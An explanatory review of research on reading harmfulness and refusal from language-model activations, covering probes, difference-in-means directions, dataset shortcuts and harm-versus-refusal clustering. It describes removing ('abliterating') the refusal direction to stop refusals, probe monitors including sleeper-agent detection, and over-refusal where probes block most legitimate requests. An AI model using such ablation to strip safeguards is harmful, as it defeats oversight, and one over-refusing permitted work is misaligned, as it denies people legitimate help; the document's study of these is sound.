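# Is harmfulness linearly separable inside language models, and does the separation last?

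## What it means for harmfulness to be linearly separable

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with poisoning someone, and to answer the rest. A model can treat the two kinds differently only if the difference shows up somewhere in the numbers it computes while processing a request. Researchers have found that it does, and that a very simple rule can often detect it. The rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a cut-off. Geometrically, the rule is a flat boundary in a space with one dimension for each number. Harmfulness is *linearly separable* in a model if a single flat boundary puts harmful and harmless requests on opposite sides, including new requests that weren't used to position the boundary.

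Several proposed safeguards depend on linear separability. A monitor can score each request for harmfulness with a few milliseconds of extra computing, and may catch harmful requests that the model goes on to answer. The same geometry can also be misused, since anyone with a copy of a model's weights can look for the direction tied to refusal and delete it.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 24 layers and keeps 896 numbers for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it:

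new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the vector at each position separately. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and its value at one token and one layer is an *activation*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates. A concept can therefore lie along any direction, and there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 412th, to represent harm.

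Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it to follow instructions, hold conversations and refuse some requests, which produces an *instruction-tuned* or chat model. A chat model receives each request inside a template, with marker tokens that end the user's turn and begin the model's.

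The template creates two natural positions for reading the model's activations. The *last instruction token* is the last token the user wrote, and the *post-instruction token* is the last template token before the model answers. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so both positions have access to the whole request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, noticed that a model may stop refusing a harmful prompt when the closing template tokens are missing. This suggested that refusal partly forms at those tokens, so they compared the two positions. *HARC* (2026), a method for making refusals more robust, follows the same convention, taking its harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and its refusal direction from the post-instruction token.

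Base models have no chat template, so to compare them with chat models, Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, took the highest value of each coordinate across all the tokens of the prompt. The choice of token positions affects which direction is found.

### Finding a direction

The simplest method is the *difference in means*. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

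r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Dividing r by its length gives a vector u of length 1, which we call the "direction" from here on. The score of an activation h is its *projection* onto u, written h · u, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It measures how far h lies along u.

Six prompts and two dimensions are enough to show the procedure. The activations below are invented.

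| Prompt | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | harmful | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Write an email that tricks people out of their passwords | harmful | (6, 4) | 6.8 |
| How do I poison a dog? | harmful | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| How do I bake bread? | harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Write an email thanking my colleagues | harmless | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| How do I train a dog? | harmless | (2, 2) | 2.8 |

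The harmful mean is (5, 5) and the harmless mean is (2, 1), so r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, which gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The prompt about poisoning a dog scores 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8. The harmful prompts average 7 and the harmless ones average 2. A cut-off halfway between, at 4.5, sorts all six prompts correctly.

A *linear probe* reaches a boundary by another route. It is a classifier with one weight per coordinate and an offset b, and an optimiser adjusts these numbers until the classifier's predictions match the labels as well as possible. In the common logistic form, the predicted probability of harm is

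p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

If the harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds with the same spread, the ideal probe weights point along the difference between their means. When the clouds are stretched, a probe can do better than the difference in means by giving less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to harm.

Researchers compare two directions using *cosine similarity*, which for vectors of length 1 is the projection of one onto the other. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Unlike in two dimensions, random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. In 896 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.03, ignoring its sign, so a cosine of 0.3 is small but well above what chance alone would give.

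### Changing activations

Scores show what an activation contains. To learn whether it affects behaviour, researchers change it while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the vector, and *ablation* subtracts whatever component the activation has along the direction:

steering: h′ = h + αr

ablation: h′ = h − (h · u)u

In the toy example, steering "How do I train a dog?" with α = 1 moves it from (2, 2) to (5, 6), the same point as "How do I poison a dog?" Ablation moves both prompts to (0.32, −0.24) because they differed only along u.

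Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this work in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They calculated a difference in means for every layer and every template token after the request, then kept the vector that best suppressed refusal when ablated and induced it when used for steering, with little other change in behaviour. Llorente-Saguer used the same subtraction but picked the layer at which the scores best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. So the direction a paper reports depends on the selection test as well as the formula.

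Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, warn about swapping a difference in means for probe weights, or the reverse. A difference in means is a displacement from one point in the space to another, whereas probe weights define how to measure a point. If the first coordinate were expressed in units a tenth the size, the displacement's first entry would grow tenfold, and the probe's first weight would have to shrink tenfold to give the same reading. The two are easy to interchange because a computer stores each as a list of 896 numbers, but probe weights that measure harmfulness well may not be a good vector to add.

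### Scoring a detector

Suppose the toy detector receives two new prompts. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless and lands at (5, 3), with a score of 5.4. That is above the cut-off of 4.5, so the detector raises a false alarm, although all three of the original harmful prompts still score higher. "Write a fake doctor's note" is harmful and lands at (3, 4), with a score of 5.0.

The usual summary of such results is the *AUROC*, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. With four prompts of each kind there are 16 pairs, and only one is in the wrong order (5.0 against 5.4), so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would stay the same if every score rose by 3, even though the old cut-off would then flag nearly everything.

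A working monitor needs a cut-off, and most of the traffic it receives is harmless. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 wrongly flagged requests. Researchers therefore also report the *detection rate at 1% false alarms*, which is the share of harmful prompts caught when the cut-off wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that this kind of figure can matter more than AUROC when monitoring is costly and the stakes are high.

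A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful prompts when few false alarms are allowed. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, Google's nine-billion-parameter safety classifier, ShieldGemma, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found the same pattern in jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts built to get round a model's refusals. For several families of attack, the detection rate changed sharply over a narrow range of false-alarm rates. Detection at 1% false alarms is also a less stable measure than AUROC. Llorente-Saguer's test set had 750 harmless prompts, so the 1% cut-off depends on the seven or eight that scored highest.

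### Why separating the training prompts proves nothing

A straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper however they are given two labels, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. With four points this can fail. If two opposite corners of a square have one label and the remaining two have the other, no straight line separates the labels. In d dimensions, separation is guaranteed for up to d + 1 points in *general position*, meaning that they have no special alignment such as three on a line.

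A flat boundary has d weights and one offset, so d + 1 free numbers. Requiring w · h + b to equal +1 for each harmful prompt and −1 for each harmless one gives one equation per prompt. As long as the equations do not outnumber the free numbers, a solution exists for any pattern of labels. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, which in Qwen2.5-0.5B gives 200 equations and 897 free numbers. Some flat boundary would therefore separate those prompts without an error even if their labels were assigned at random. With 1,794 prompts, half of all possible labellings would still be separable.

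In practice, linear probes often separate their training data perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on fitting probes, tested six datasets on subjects such as sarcasm, hate speech and facts about cities, at 28 layers each. A linear classifier separated the training examples perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases. Because perfect separation of training data is so common across subjects and layers, it is very weak evidence that a model represents a particular subject.

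A difference in means is less flexible, because no optimiser searches for a boundary that works. It still separates its own training prompts better than new ones, because each training prompt shifts its group's average slightly towards itself.

Evidence of linear separability should come from new data. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on one set of prompts, chose the layer on another and measured performance on a third. Choosing the best of 24 layers on the test prompts would have inflated the result, because that choice is itself a form of fitting. Barez and colleagues also recommend a *control task*, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels. The gap in accuracy between the real and random labels indicates how much of the probe's performance comes from the activations and how much from its capacity to memorise.

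New prompts can differ a little or a lot from the ones a probe was trained on. Prompts held back from the same collection share its patterns of wording, so a probe that relies on those patterns will pass. Prompts from another collection are a harder test, and pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label are harder still.

### Why anyone expected a flat boundary

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. In 2013 researchers found that in vectors learned from word statistics, the step from "women" to "men" was roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists such offsets among the evidence for the hypothesis, along with the success of linear probes. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gave an early theoretical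 account, showing that in a simplified mathematical model of text, the next-token objective and the tendencies of gradient descent (the standard training procedure) together favour linear representations.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts another explanation, which concerns truth and is based on the training data. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a general signal for truth helps to predict the next token. Harmful text may cluster similarly, though the argument about truth does not establish that.

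Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, that they suit only some. The evidence favours the weak version. For example, models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Whether a direction captures harmfulness well therefore has to be measured.

### Readable, unique, used

Discussions of a "harm direction" tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a linear rule can read harm from the activations, that only one direction works for this, and that the model itself uses that direction.

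If a direction performs well on new data, that is evidence that harmfulness can be read from the model's activations, but little evidence that the direction is the only one that works. In the toy example, either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate alone separates the six original prompts, although the two axes are perpendicular. Llorente-Saguer found something similar in four chat models. A direction based on the highest values across the prompt lay about 73 degrees from one based on the post-instruction token (a cosine of roughly 0.3), yet each had an AUROC of about 0.99 on the kind of reading it came from. To test whether a direction is unique, a researcher has to remove it, fit a new one, and check whether any signal is left.

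Use by the model is the hardest of the three to establish. A probe may detect something that only correlates with harm, or information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probes as a source of hypotheses that interventions must then test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features that probes weighted heavily with those that a model's output was sensitive to. Many of the probes' features had little influence on the output, but a smaller, shared set consistently affected both the probes' predictions and the output.

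Interventions also have limits. If ablating a direction changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. If steering works, the added vector has influenced the behaviour, but possibly by disturbing several features at once or through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Arditi and colleagues' ablations stopped chat models refusing, which is strong evidence that refusal depends on the direction they ablated, but it does not establish whether the models use that direction to detect harm.

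Readability can be enough for a monitor that only raises a flag. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction built from yes and no answers to simple questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The experimenters attributed this to the activations with and without the triggered behaviour lying so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them.

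## Whether probes detect harm or the wording of the test sets

The strongest case for linear separability comes from Llorente-Saguer, who tested 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models come from four families, each with a base model, a chat model and an *abliterated* model, which is a chat model with weights edited to remove the refusal direction. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of direct requests for harmful help, and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

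The best direction came from an optimiser that started at the difference in means and then maximised a smoothed version of the AUROC:

average of σ(w · (x⁺ − x⁻)) over all pairs

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations for a harmful and a harmless prompt, w is the direction, and σ is the logistic function that probes use to turn a score into a probability. A pair contributes nearly 1 if the harmful prompt scores far above the harmless one, and nearly 0 if it scores far below. Counting each pair as exactly 1 or 0 would give the true AUROC, but the optimiser needs a function that changes gradually.

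On new prompts, the 12 directions had a mean AUROC of 0.982, and none fell below 0.970. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught 79.7% of harmful prompts on average. The plain difference in means had a similar AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 70.6%. In the four chat models, reading the post-instruction token instead of the highest values across the prompt raised the detection rate from 81% to 91%. Two dedicated safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, caught 93% and 99.6%. They are separate models, with eight and seven billion parameters respectively, and have to process each prompt themselves.

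The directions also worked on datasets that were not used to fit them. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are two more sets of harmful requests. The harmless part of XSTest has 250 prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The table gives the AUROC for each pairing, averaged over the 12 models.

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
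| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The lowest figure for any single model on an unseen collection was 0.941, which is good evidence that the directions detect something several harmful collections share.

In all three rows, the last column shows that XSTest's prompts were easier to separate from harmful prompts than Alpaca's were, even though XSTest's were written to resemble harmful ones. This may be because XSTest consists mostly of short questions, while the harmful collections and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions. A direction that responded partly to sentence form would produce this pattern.

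### The full stop at the end

Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from the prompts before fitting the probes, because it distinguished the two datasets. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, whereas only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts end in punctuation. A classifier using only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, which was higher than that of the probes.

Llorente-Saguer's earlier paper, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), used AdvBench, Alpaca and XSTest without describing any such step, and it read the activation at the last token. Its detector, built from harmless prompts alone, measured the angle between each activation and a reference direction, and it separated AdvBench from XSTest perfectly in all six models tested. The angles varied by only 0.03 to 0.05 radians for the harmful prompts, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for the harmless ones. One would expect roughly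 this pattern if the last token of every harmful prompt was a full stop. Llorente-Saguer suspects that AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence template.

In the later study, a similar detector had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.77. The missing full stops may explain some of the drop, but Llorente-Saguer also changed the reference direction and the method of combining tokens.

Stripping punctuation removes one known shortcut, but others may remain. As a baseline, Llorente-Saguer also scored the prompts along one random direction in each model, using whichever sign gave the higher AUROC. The resulting AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. A random direction has no special connection with harm, so the collections probably differ in other broad ways. They may differ in length, for example, because taking the highest value of each coordinate across all tokens tends to give longer prompts higher values.

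### Failure on unseen datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly learn the wording of their training sets. They tested probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, reading the last token at the last layer. Each probe was a support vector machine, another standard classifier. Accuracy was always above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts.

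They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three unseen sets. Dolly is a harmless collection, so accuracy on it is the share of prompts that the probe correctly let through. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share caught. Some of the results:

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly let through | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
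|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

No probe detected more than 43.4% of either harmful set. Using a larger model did not prevent this failure, and probes did worse on the 70-billion-parameter Llama than on the 8-billion-parameter one.

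To test how much of the original 98% required a language model, Wang and colleagues next trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count words or short phrases and treat each as a separate piece of evidence. On the same collections, these had accuracies of 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for toxicity and jailbreak datasets, where a classifier using only words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. A high score on such datasets is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects anything more than wording, although these results don't prove that probes rely on the same words.

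### Swapping the harmful content

For the most direct test in *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as harmless.

The probes still flagged most of the harmless rewrites as harmful. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained with AdvBench and Alpaca, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original data to 20.6% on the rewrites, meaning it called 79.4% of them harmful. Across three models and four harmful collections, accuracy on the rewrites ranged from 8% to 37%. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better than the support vector machine in the one model where Wang and colleagues compared them.

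Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase the swapped prompts without changing their harmless meaning. Probe accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench returned to 96.0%. They concluded that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful instructions. They also found that the probes depended on individual words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in probes that confused talk about game strategy with real harmful intent.

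One weakness of the swap test is that some of the rewrites may be nonsense, which doesn't fairly represent harmless text. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and the instructions included "lauder clothes" as an example substitute for "launder money".

The recovery after paraphrasing is hard to interpret. These probes tended to classify harmful prompts from unseen datasets as harmless, so they might have classified a paraphrase as harmless simply because its wording was new. Ruling this out would require paraphrasing the harmful originals as well and checking that the probes still classified them as harmful.

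Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the models fail to understand harm. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the answers were at least 96.5% correct on two harmful collections and two harmless ones. But these were the original prompts, which a model could classify largely by their alarming words. Asking the same question about the swapped prompts would test understanding better.

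### High scores from an untrained model

A probe that scores well on an untrained model can't be detecting anything the model has learned about harm. The Allen Institute for AI has made this test possible for OLMo 3 7B by releasing copies saved throughout training. Researchers fitted difference-in-means directions in 39 of these copies, starting with the randomly initialized model. They used harmful prompts from up to seven BeaverTails categories and harmless prompts from Alpaca.

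The AUROC was about 0.9 even at initialisation. A model with random weights still gives every token its own vector, and its layers mix these vectors without erasing the differences between them. A linear probe can therefore detect roughly which words a prompt contains, so in an untrained model it is in effect a word-count classifier.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. Early scores in some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Those for violence and privacy stayed close to the maximum, so the rewriting must have left other surface cues in place.

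Matched sets worked better. When the researchers compared AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with Wang and colleagues' swapped versions, the untrained model scored near chance, and the AUROC rose over the course of training. This is some of the better evidence that a trained model represents more than the words, since the words alone were no longer enough at the start. (The later section on pretraining follows the directions through the rest of OLMo 3's training.)

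When the harmless side consisted of the paraphrased versions instead, high scores early in training returned. Paraphrasing only one side had again given the two sides different sentence patterns, and this difference could also explain much of the recovery that Wang and colleagues saw.

### Whether the two papers conflict

Llorente-Saguer reports directions that transfer to new harmful collections with an AUROC of at least 0.94. Wang and colleagues report several probes that caught almost none of the prompts in a new harmful collection, and one that caught no HarmBench prompts. Both used AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca, but their experiments differed in several ways, which may explain the conflicting results.

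Llorente-Saguer chose the best layer for each model, while Wang and colleagues mainly used the last one. The difference probably matters little, because Wang and colleagues' probes did poorly on AdvBench at every layer reported for Llama-3.1-8B. They caught 23.3% of it at the first layer, 31.7% at the middle one and 41.7% at the last, all far below their accuracy on familiar data.

The choice of metric matters more. Accuracy depends on a cut-off carried over from the training data, so a *threshold shift*, in which all scores on a new dataset move together, would reduce it but leave the AUROC unchanged. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that a cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, OR-Bench.

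A threshold shift can't be the whole explanation, however. Wang and colleagues' probe for Llama-3.1-70B, trained on BeaverTailsEval, wrongly flagged 14.4% of Dolly prompts and caught 13.0% of HarmBench prompts. Even if every HarmBench prompt it missed scored above every Dolly prompt it let through, the AUROC would be at most 0.87. Llorente-Saguer's directions averaged 0.96 on HarmBench, though against a different harmless set, so Wang and colleagues' probe was probably also worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

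The training sets are a likely reason that these probes transfer worse than Llorente-Saguer's. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions, which are mostly questions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, which is mostly instructions. A probe could therefore do well in training by treating questions as harmful. It would then miss many of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, which are mostly instructions, and flag some of the many innocent questions in Dolly. Llorente-Saguer trained on both harmful and harmless instructions, which removes this shortcut and leaves a direction that transfers better to other harmful instructions. Confirming this would require training both types of probe on both pairs of datasets.

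The biggest remaining difference is that only Wang and colleagues tested harmless prompts with the same form as the harmful ones. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, has since come close to running this test on Llorente-Saguer's method. Schwarz fitted a difference in means on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, stripped the final punctuation and took the highest value of each coordinate, as Llorente-Saguer had done. The main test set had 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and with similar phrasing. A typical pair would contrast deploying a piece of malware with analysing it after an attack.

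In five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on AdvBench against XSTest, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the matched pairs. Schwarz set each model's cut-off to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts. On the matched pairs, these cut-offs still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 out of 70 in Llama 3.1 8B. The same cut-offs blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a probe that does well on XSTest may still block legitimate work in sensitive areas.

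Still, the directions did better than word-based classifiers trained on the same 200 prompts, which dropped from about 0.98 to between 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than guessing. The activation score was higher for the harmful request than for its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But scores also vary a lot from topic to topic, so a harmless request about malware can outscore a harmful request about something else. Resetting the cut-off on some of the pairs and testing it on the others still left an average error rate of 23% to 33%.

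Better training data helped a lot. In three of the models, Schwarz fitted a direction to 3,008 requests from 43 categories, giving less weight to directions in which activations vary for other reasons. The direction ranked the requests in the matched pairs with an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974, although it wasn't trained on any of them. With cut-offs fixed in advance, this method and a related one caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On three other sets of pairs, they blocked at most 14% of the harmless requests but caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones.

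The two papers are mostly compatible. Llorente-Saguer shows that a linear rule can tell openly harmful instructions from everyday ones, including in collections it wasn't fitted on. Wang and colleagues show that such a rule can depend heavily on phrasing. Schwarz finds that a direction fitted in Llorente-Saguer's way is much worse at separating harm from legitimate work on the same subject. A different linear rule can do better at this task, but comparing AdvBench with Alpaca is a poor way to find it.

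### Controls that a convincing study needs

The harmless prompts in a test set need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones, because they can change a probe's score substantially. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models using XSTest, then tested how well they separated toxic OR-Bench prompts from ordinary Alpaca instructions. The AUROC was 0.944 to 0.998, but it fell to 0.669 to 0.840 when the same probes had to separate the same toxic prompts from OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. The probes also raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of those benign prompts.

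A word-only classifier, trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe, measures how well wording alone predicts harmfulness. In Tsatsos's experiment, the best word-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench it had an AUROC of 0.640, and the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes in these models therefore outperformed the word-only classifier, but the size of their advantage depended on the test set.

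Researchers can also design test sets to remove wording cues. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a word-based classifier was worst at telling from harmless ones. A more demanding approach is to write minimal pairs, which differ only in the words that decide the label. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) did this for moral judgments, using pairs that share a morally loaded verb and differ only in context. Its probes scored 0.20 to 0.28 above the level that words alone could reach.

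Even matched pairs need the word-only check. Word-based classifiers that Schwarz trained on some of the 70 pairs had an AUROC of about 0.95 on the rest. The harmful and legitimate requests evidently used consistently different words, perhaps because language models had written them. A probe trained on such pairs could learn the same differences in wording. The check is more reliable on the much larger minimal-pair datasets discussed in the section on model size.

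Probing an untrained copy of the model is another useful baseline, since it can expose cues that a word count misses, such as sentence structure. Any paraphrasing should cover both harmful and harmless prompts, so that it doesn't create a new difference between them. If a study is meant to support a monitor, researchers should fix the cut-off before looking at the test data, then report how many harmful prompts the monitor catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, alongside the AUROC.

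## The harmfulness direction and the refusal direction

A chat model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a probe that separates the two groups may be detecting the coming refusal instead of the harm. Matching the wording of the harmful and harmless requests doesn't solve this, because the model will usually still refuse only the harmful ones. If the probe detects refusal, a monitor built on it would miss the harmful requests the model is about to answer.

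### One direction that controls refusal

Research on refusal directions grew quickly after a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who selected a vector for its effect on refusals. They also required that ablating it leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, because an ablation that reduced the model's output to gibberish would stop refusals too.

They found a suitable direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model asked how to make a cake normally starts explaining, but with the refusal direction added it apologises and says it cannot provide the information.

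Others have reproduced the effect, though it is sometimes weaker. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablating a direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusals of benign requests stayed at zero. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used the same method to find and remove a direction in three chat models. Refusals of new harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo 3 7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B.

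These experiments don't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect and acknowledged that it might represent something like harm or danger. If it does, ablation stops refusals by removing the signal that a request is dangerous, and steering causes them by adding that signal to harmless requests. Alternatively, the model may represent harm elsewhere, and the refusal direction may act later, on the decision or on the wording of the reply. Both accounts predict the same changes in refusal rates.

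### Separating harm from refusal

The usual prompt sets can't settle this because harm and refusal vary together in them. Suppose, as a simplification, that harm shifts a prompt's average activation by a vector a, that refusal shifts it by a vector b, and that the two shifts simply add. If m is the average for accepted harmless prompts, the averages for the four possible kinds of prompt are:

accepted harmless: m

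accepted harmful: m + a

refused harmless: m + b

refused harmful: m + a + b

Comparing refused harmful prompts with accepted harmless ones gives a + b, the combined difference due to harmfulness and refusal. More prompts of the same kinds would make the estimate of this sum more precise, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from harmfulness. Separating the two requires cases where the model wrongly answered a harmful request or wrongly refused a harmless one.

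Zhao and colleagues collected all four kinds of prompt for chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The prompts were direct instructions without jailbreak wording, so the models' mistakes did not result from an attack.

The refused harmful prompts and the accepted harmless prompts each formed a cluster of activations. Zhao and colleagues then checked which cluster the mistakes fell closer to, layer by layer, at the last instruction token and at the post-instruction token. One of their measures was a difference between two cosine similarities:

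s = cos(h, refused harmful cluster) − cos(h, accepted harmless cluster)

If an activation h had a cosine of 0.7 with the first cluster and 0.5 with the second, to take invented numbers, s would be 0.2 and the prompt would count as closer to the refused harmful ones. The results for the two kinds of mistake were:

| Prompt | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the post-instruction token |
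|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, prompts cluster by whether they are harmful, regardless of whether the model goes on to refuse them. A few tokens later, they cluster by whether the model refuses. The only tokens added after the instruction are the template's fixed markers, so the change must come from the model's own processing.

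### What the clusters can and can't show

In the additive model, an accepted harmful prompt sits at m + a. Its distance from the refused harmful average is the length of b, and its distance from the accepted harmless average is the length of a. It is therefore closer to the harmful cluster whenever harm shifts the activations more than refusal does. The same condition puts a refused harmless prompt closer to the harmless cluster. So the table shows that harm has the larger effect at the last instruction token and refusal has the larger effect at the post-instruction token. Either position may still contain some of both, so Zhao and colleagues write that models "mainly" encode harmfulness at the first and refusal at the second.

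They repeated the test at all the template tokens after the instruction and at the three tokens before them. The last instruction token was the only position where, in all the models, both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched the request's harmfulness. A few tokens earlier, a model may not yet have reached the word that makes a request harmful. A monitor that reads harmfulness this way therefore has to read it at the last instruction token.

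AdvBench and Alpaca instructions also differ in their final punctuation, and this difference would be most visible at the last instruction token. If the punctuation isn't stripped, a direction fitted at this token on those two datasets could separate full stops from words instead of harmful instructions from harmless ones.

The refused harmless prompts are some evidence against another shortcut, in which the clusters at the last instruction token reflect alarming words rather than harmfulness. Models tend to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, so under this shortcut the refused prompts should have landed among the harmful ones, but they landed among the harmless ones. Similarly, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* plotted activations at a middle layer and found that wrongly refused prompts overlapped with prompts the model had accepted. But the plot reduced the activations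 to two dimensions, so the groups could still be separate in the full space.

Zhao and colleagues raise a stronger objection to their own reading of the post-instruction token. That position may also encode harmfulness, and the model may sometimes misclassify requests. It would then answer harmful requests that it placed in the harmless cluster and refuse harmless ones that it placed in the harmful cluster. The clusters would match behaviour perfectly even though nothing at that token represented refusal as such. More clustering can't exclude this possibility, so they turned to steering.

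They also compared the two positions prompt by prompt. They use the word "belief" for the cluster that an activation is closer to, so each prompt has a harmfulness belief at the last instruction token and a refusal belief at the post-instruction token. The two often agree, but sometimes a model refuses a request whose harmfulness activation is closer to the harmless cluster, or answers one whose activation is closer to the harmful cluster. Some jailbreak prompts produce the second pattern. "Belief" here only describes a position in activation space, and the clusters alone don't show that this position affects what the model does.

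### The angle between the directions

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations at the last instruction token. They took the refusal direction from the post-instruction token. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees), so they are far from identical. They are still slightly related, because random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of the smallest Llama 2 model typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

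Reblitz-Richardson found a similar cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests well in this model, with their average scores about five standard deviations apart. So the separation isn't limited to older chat models that answer straight away.

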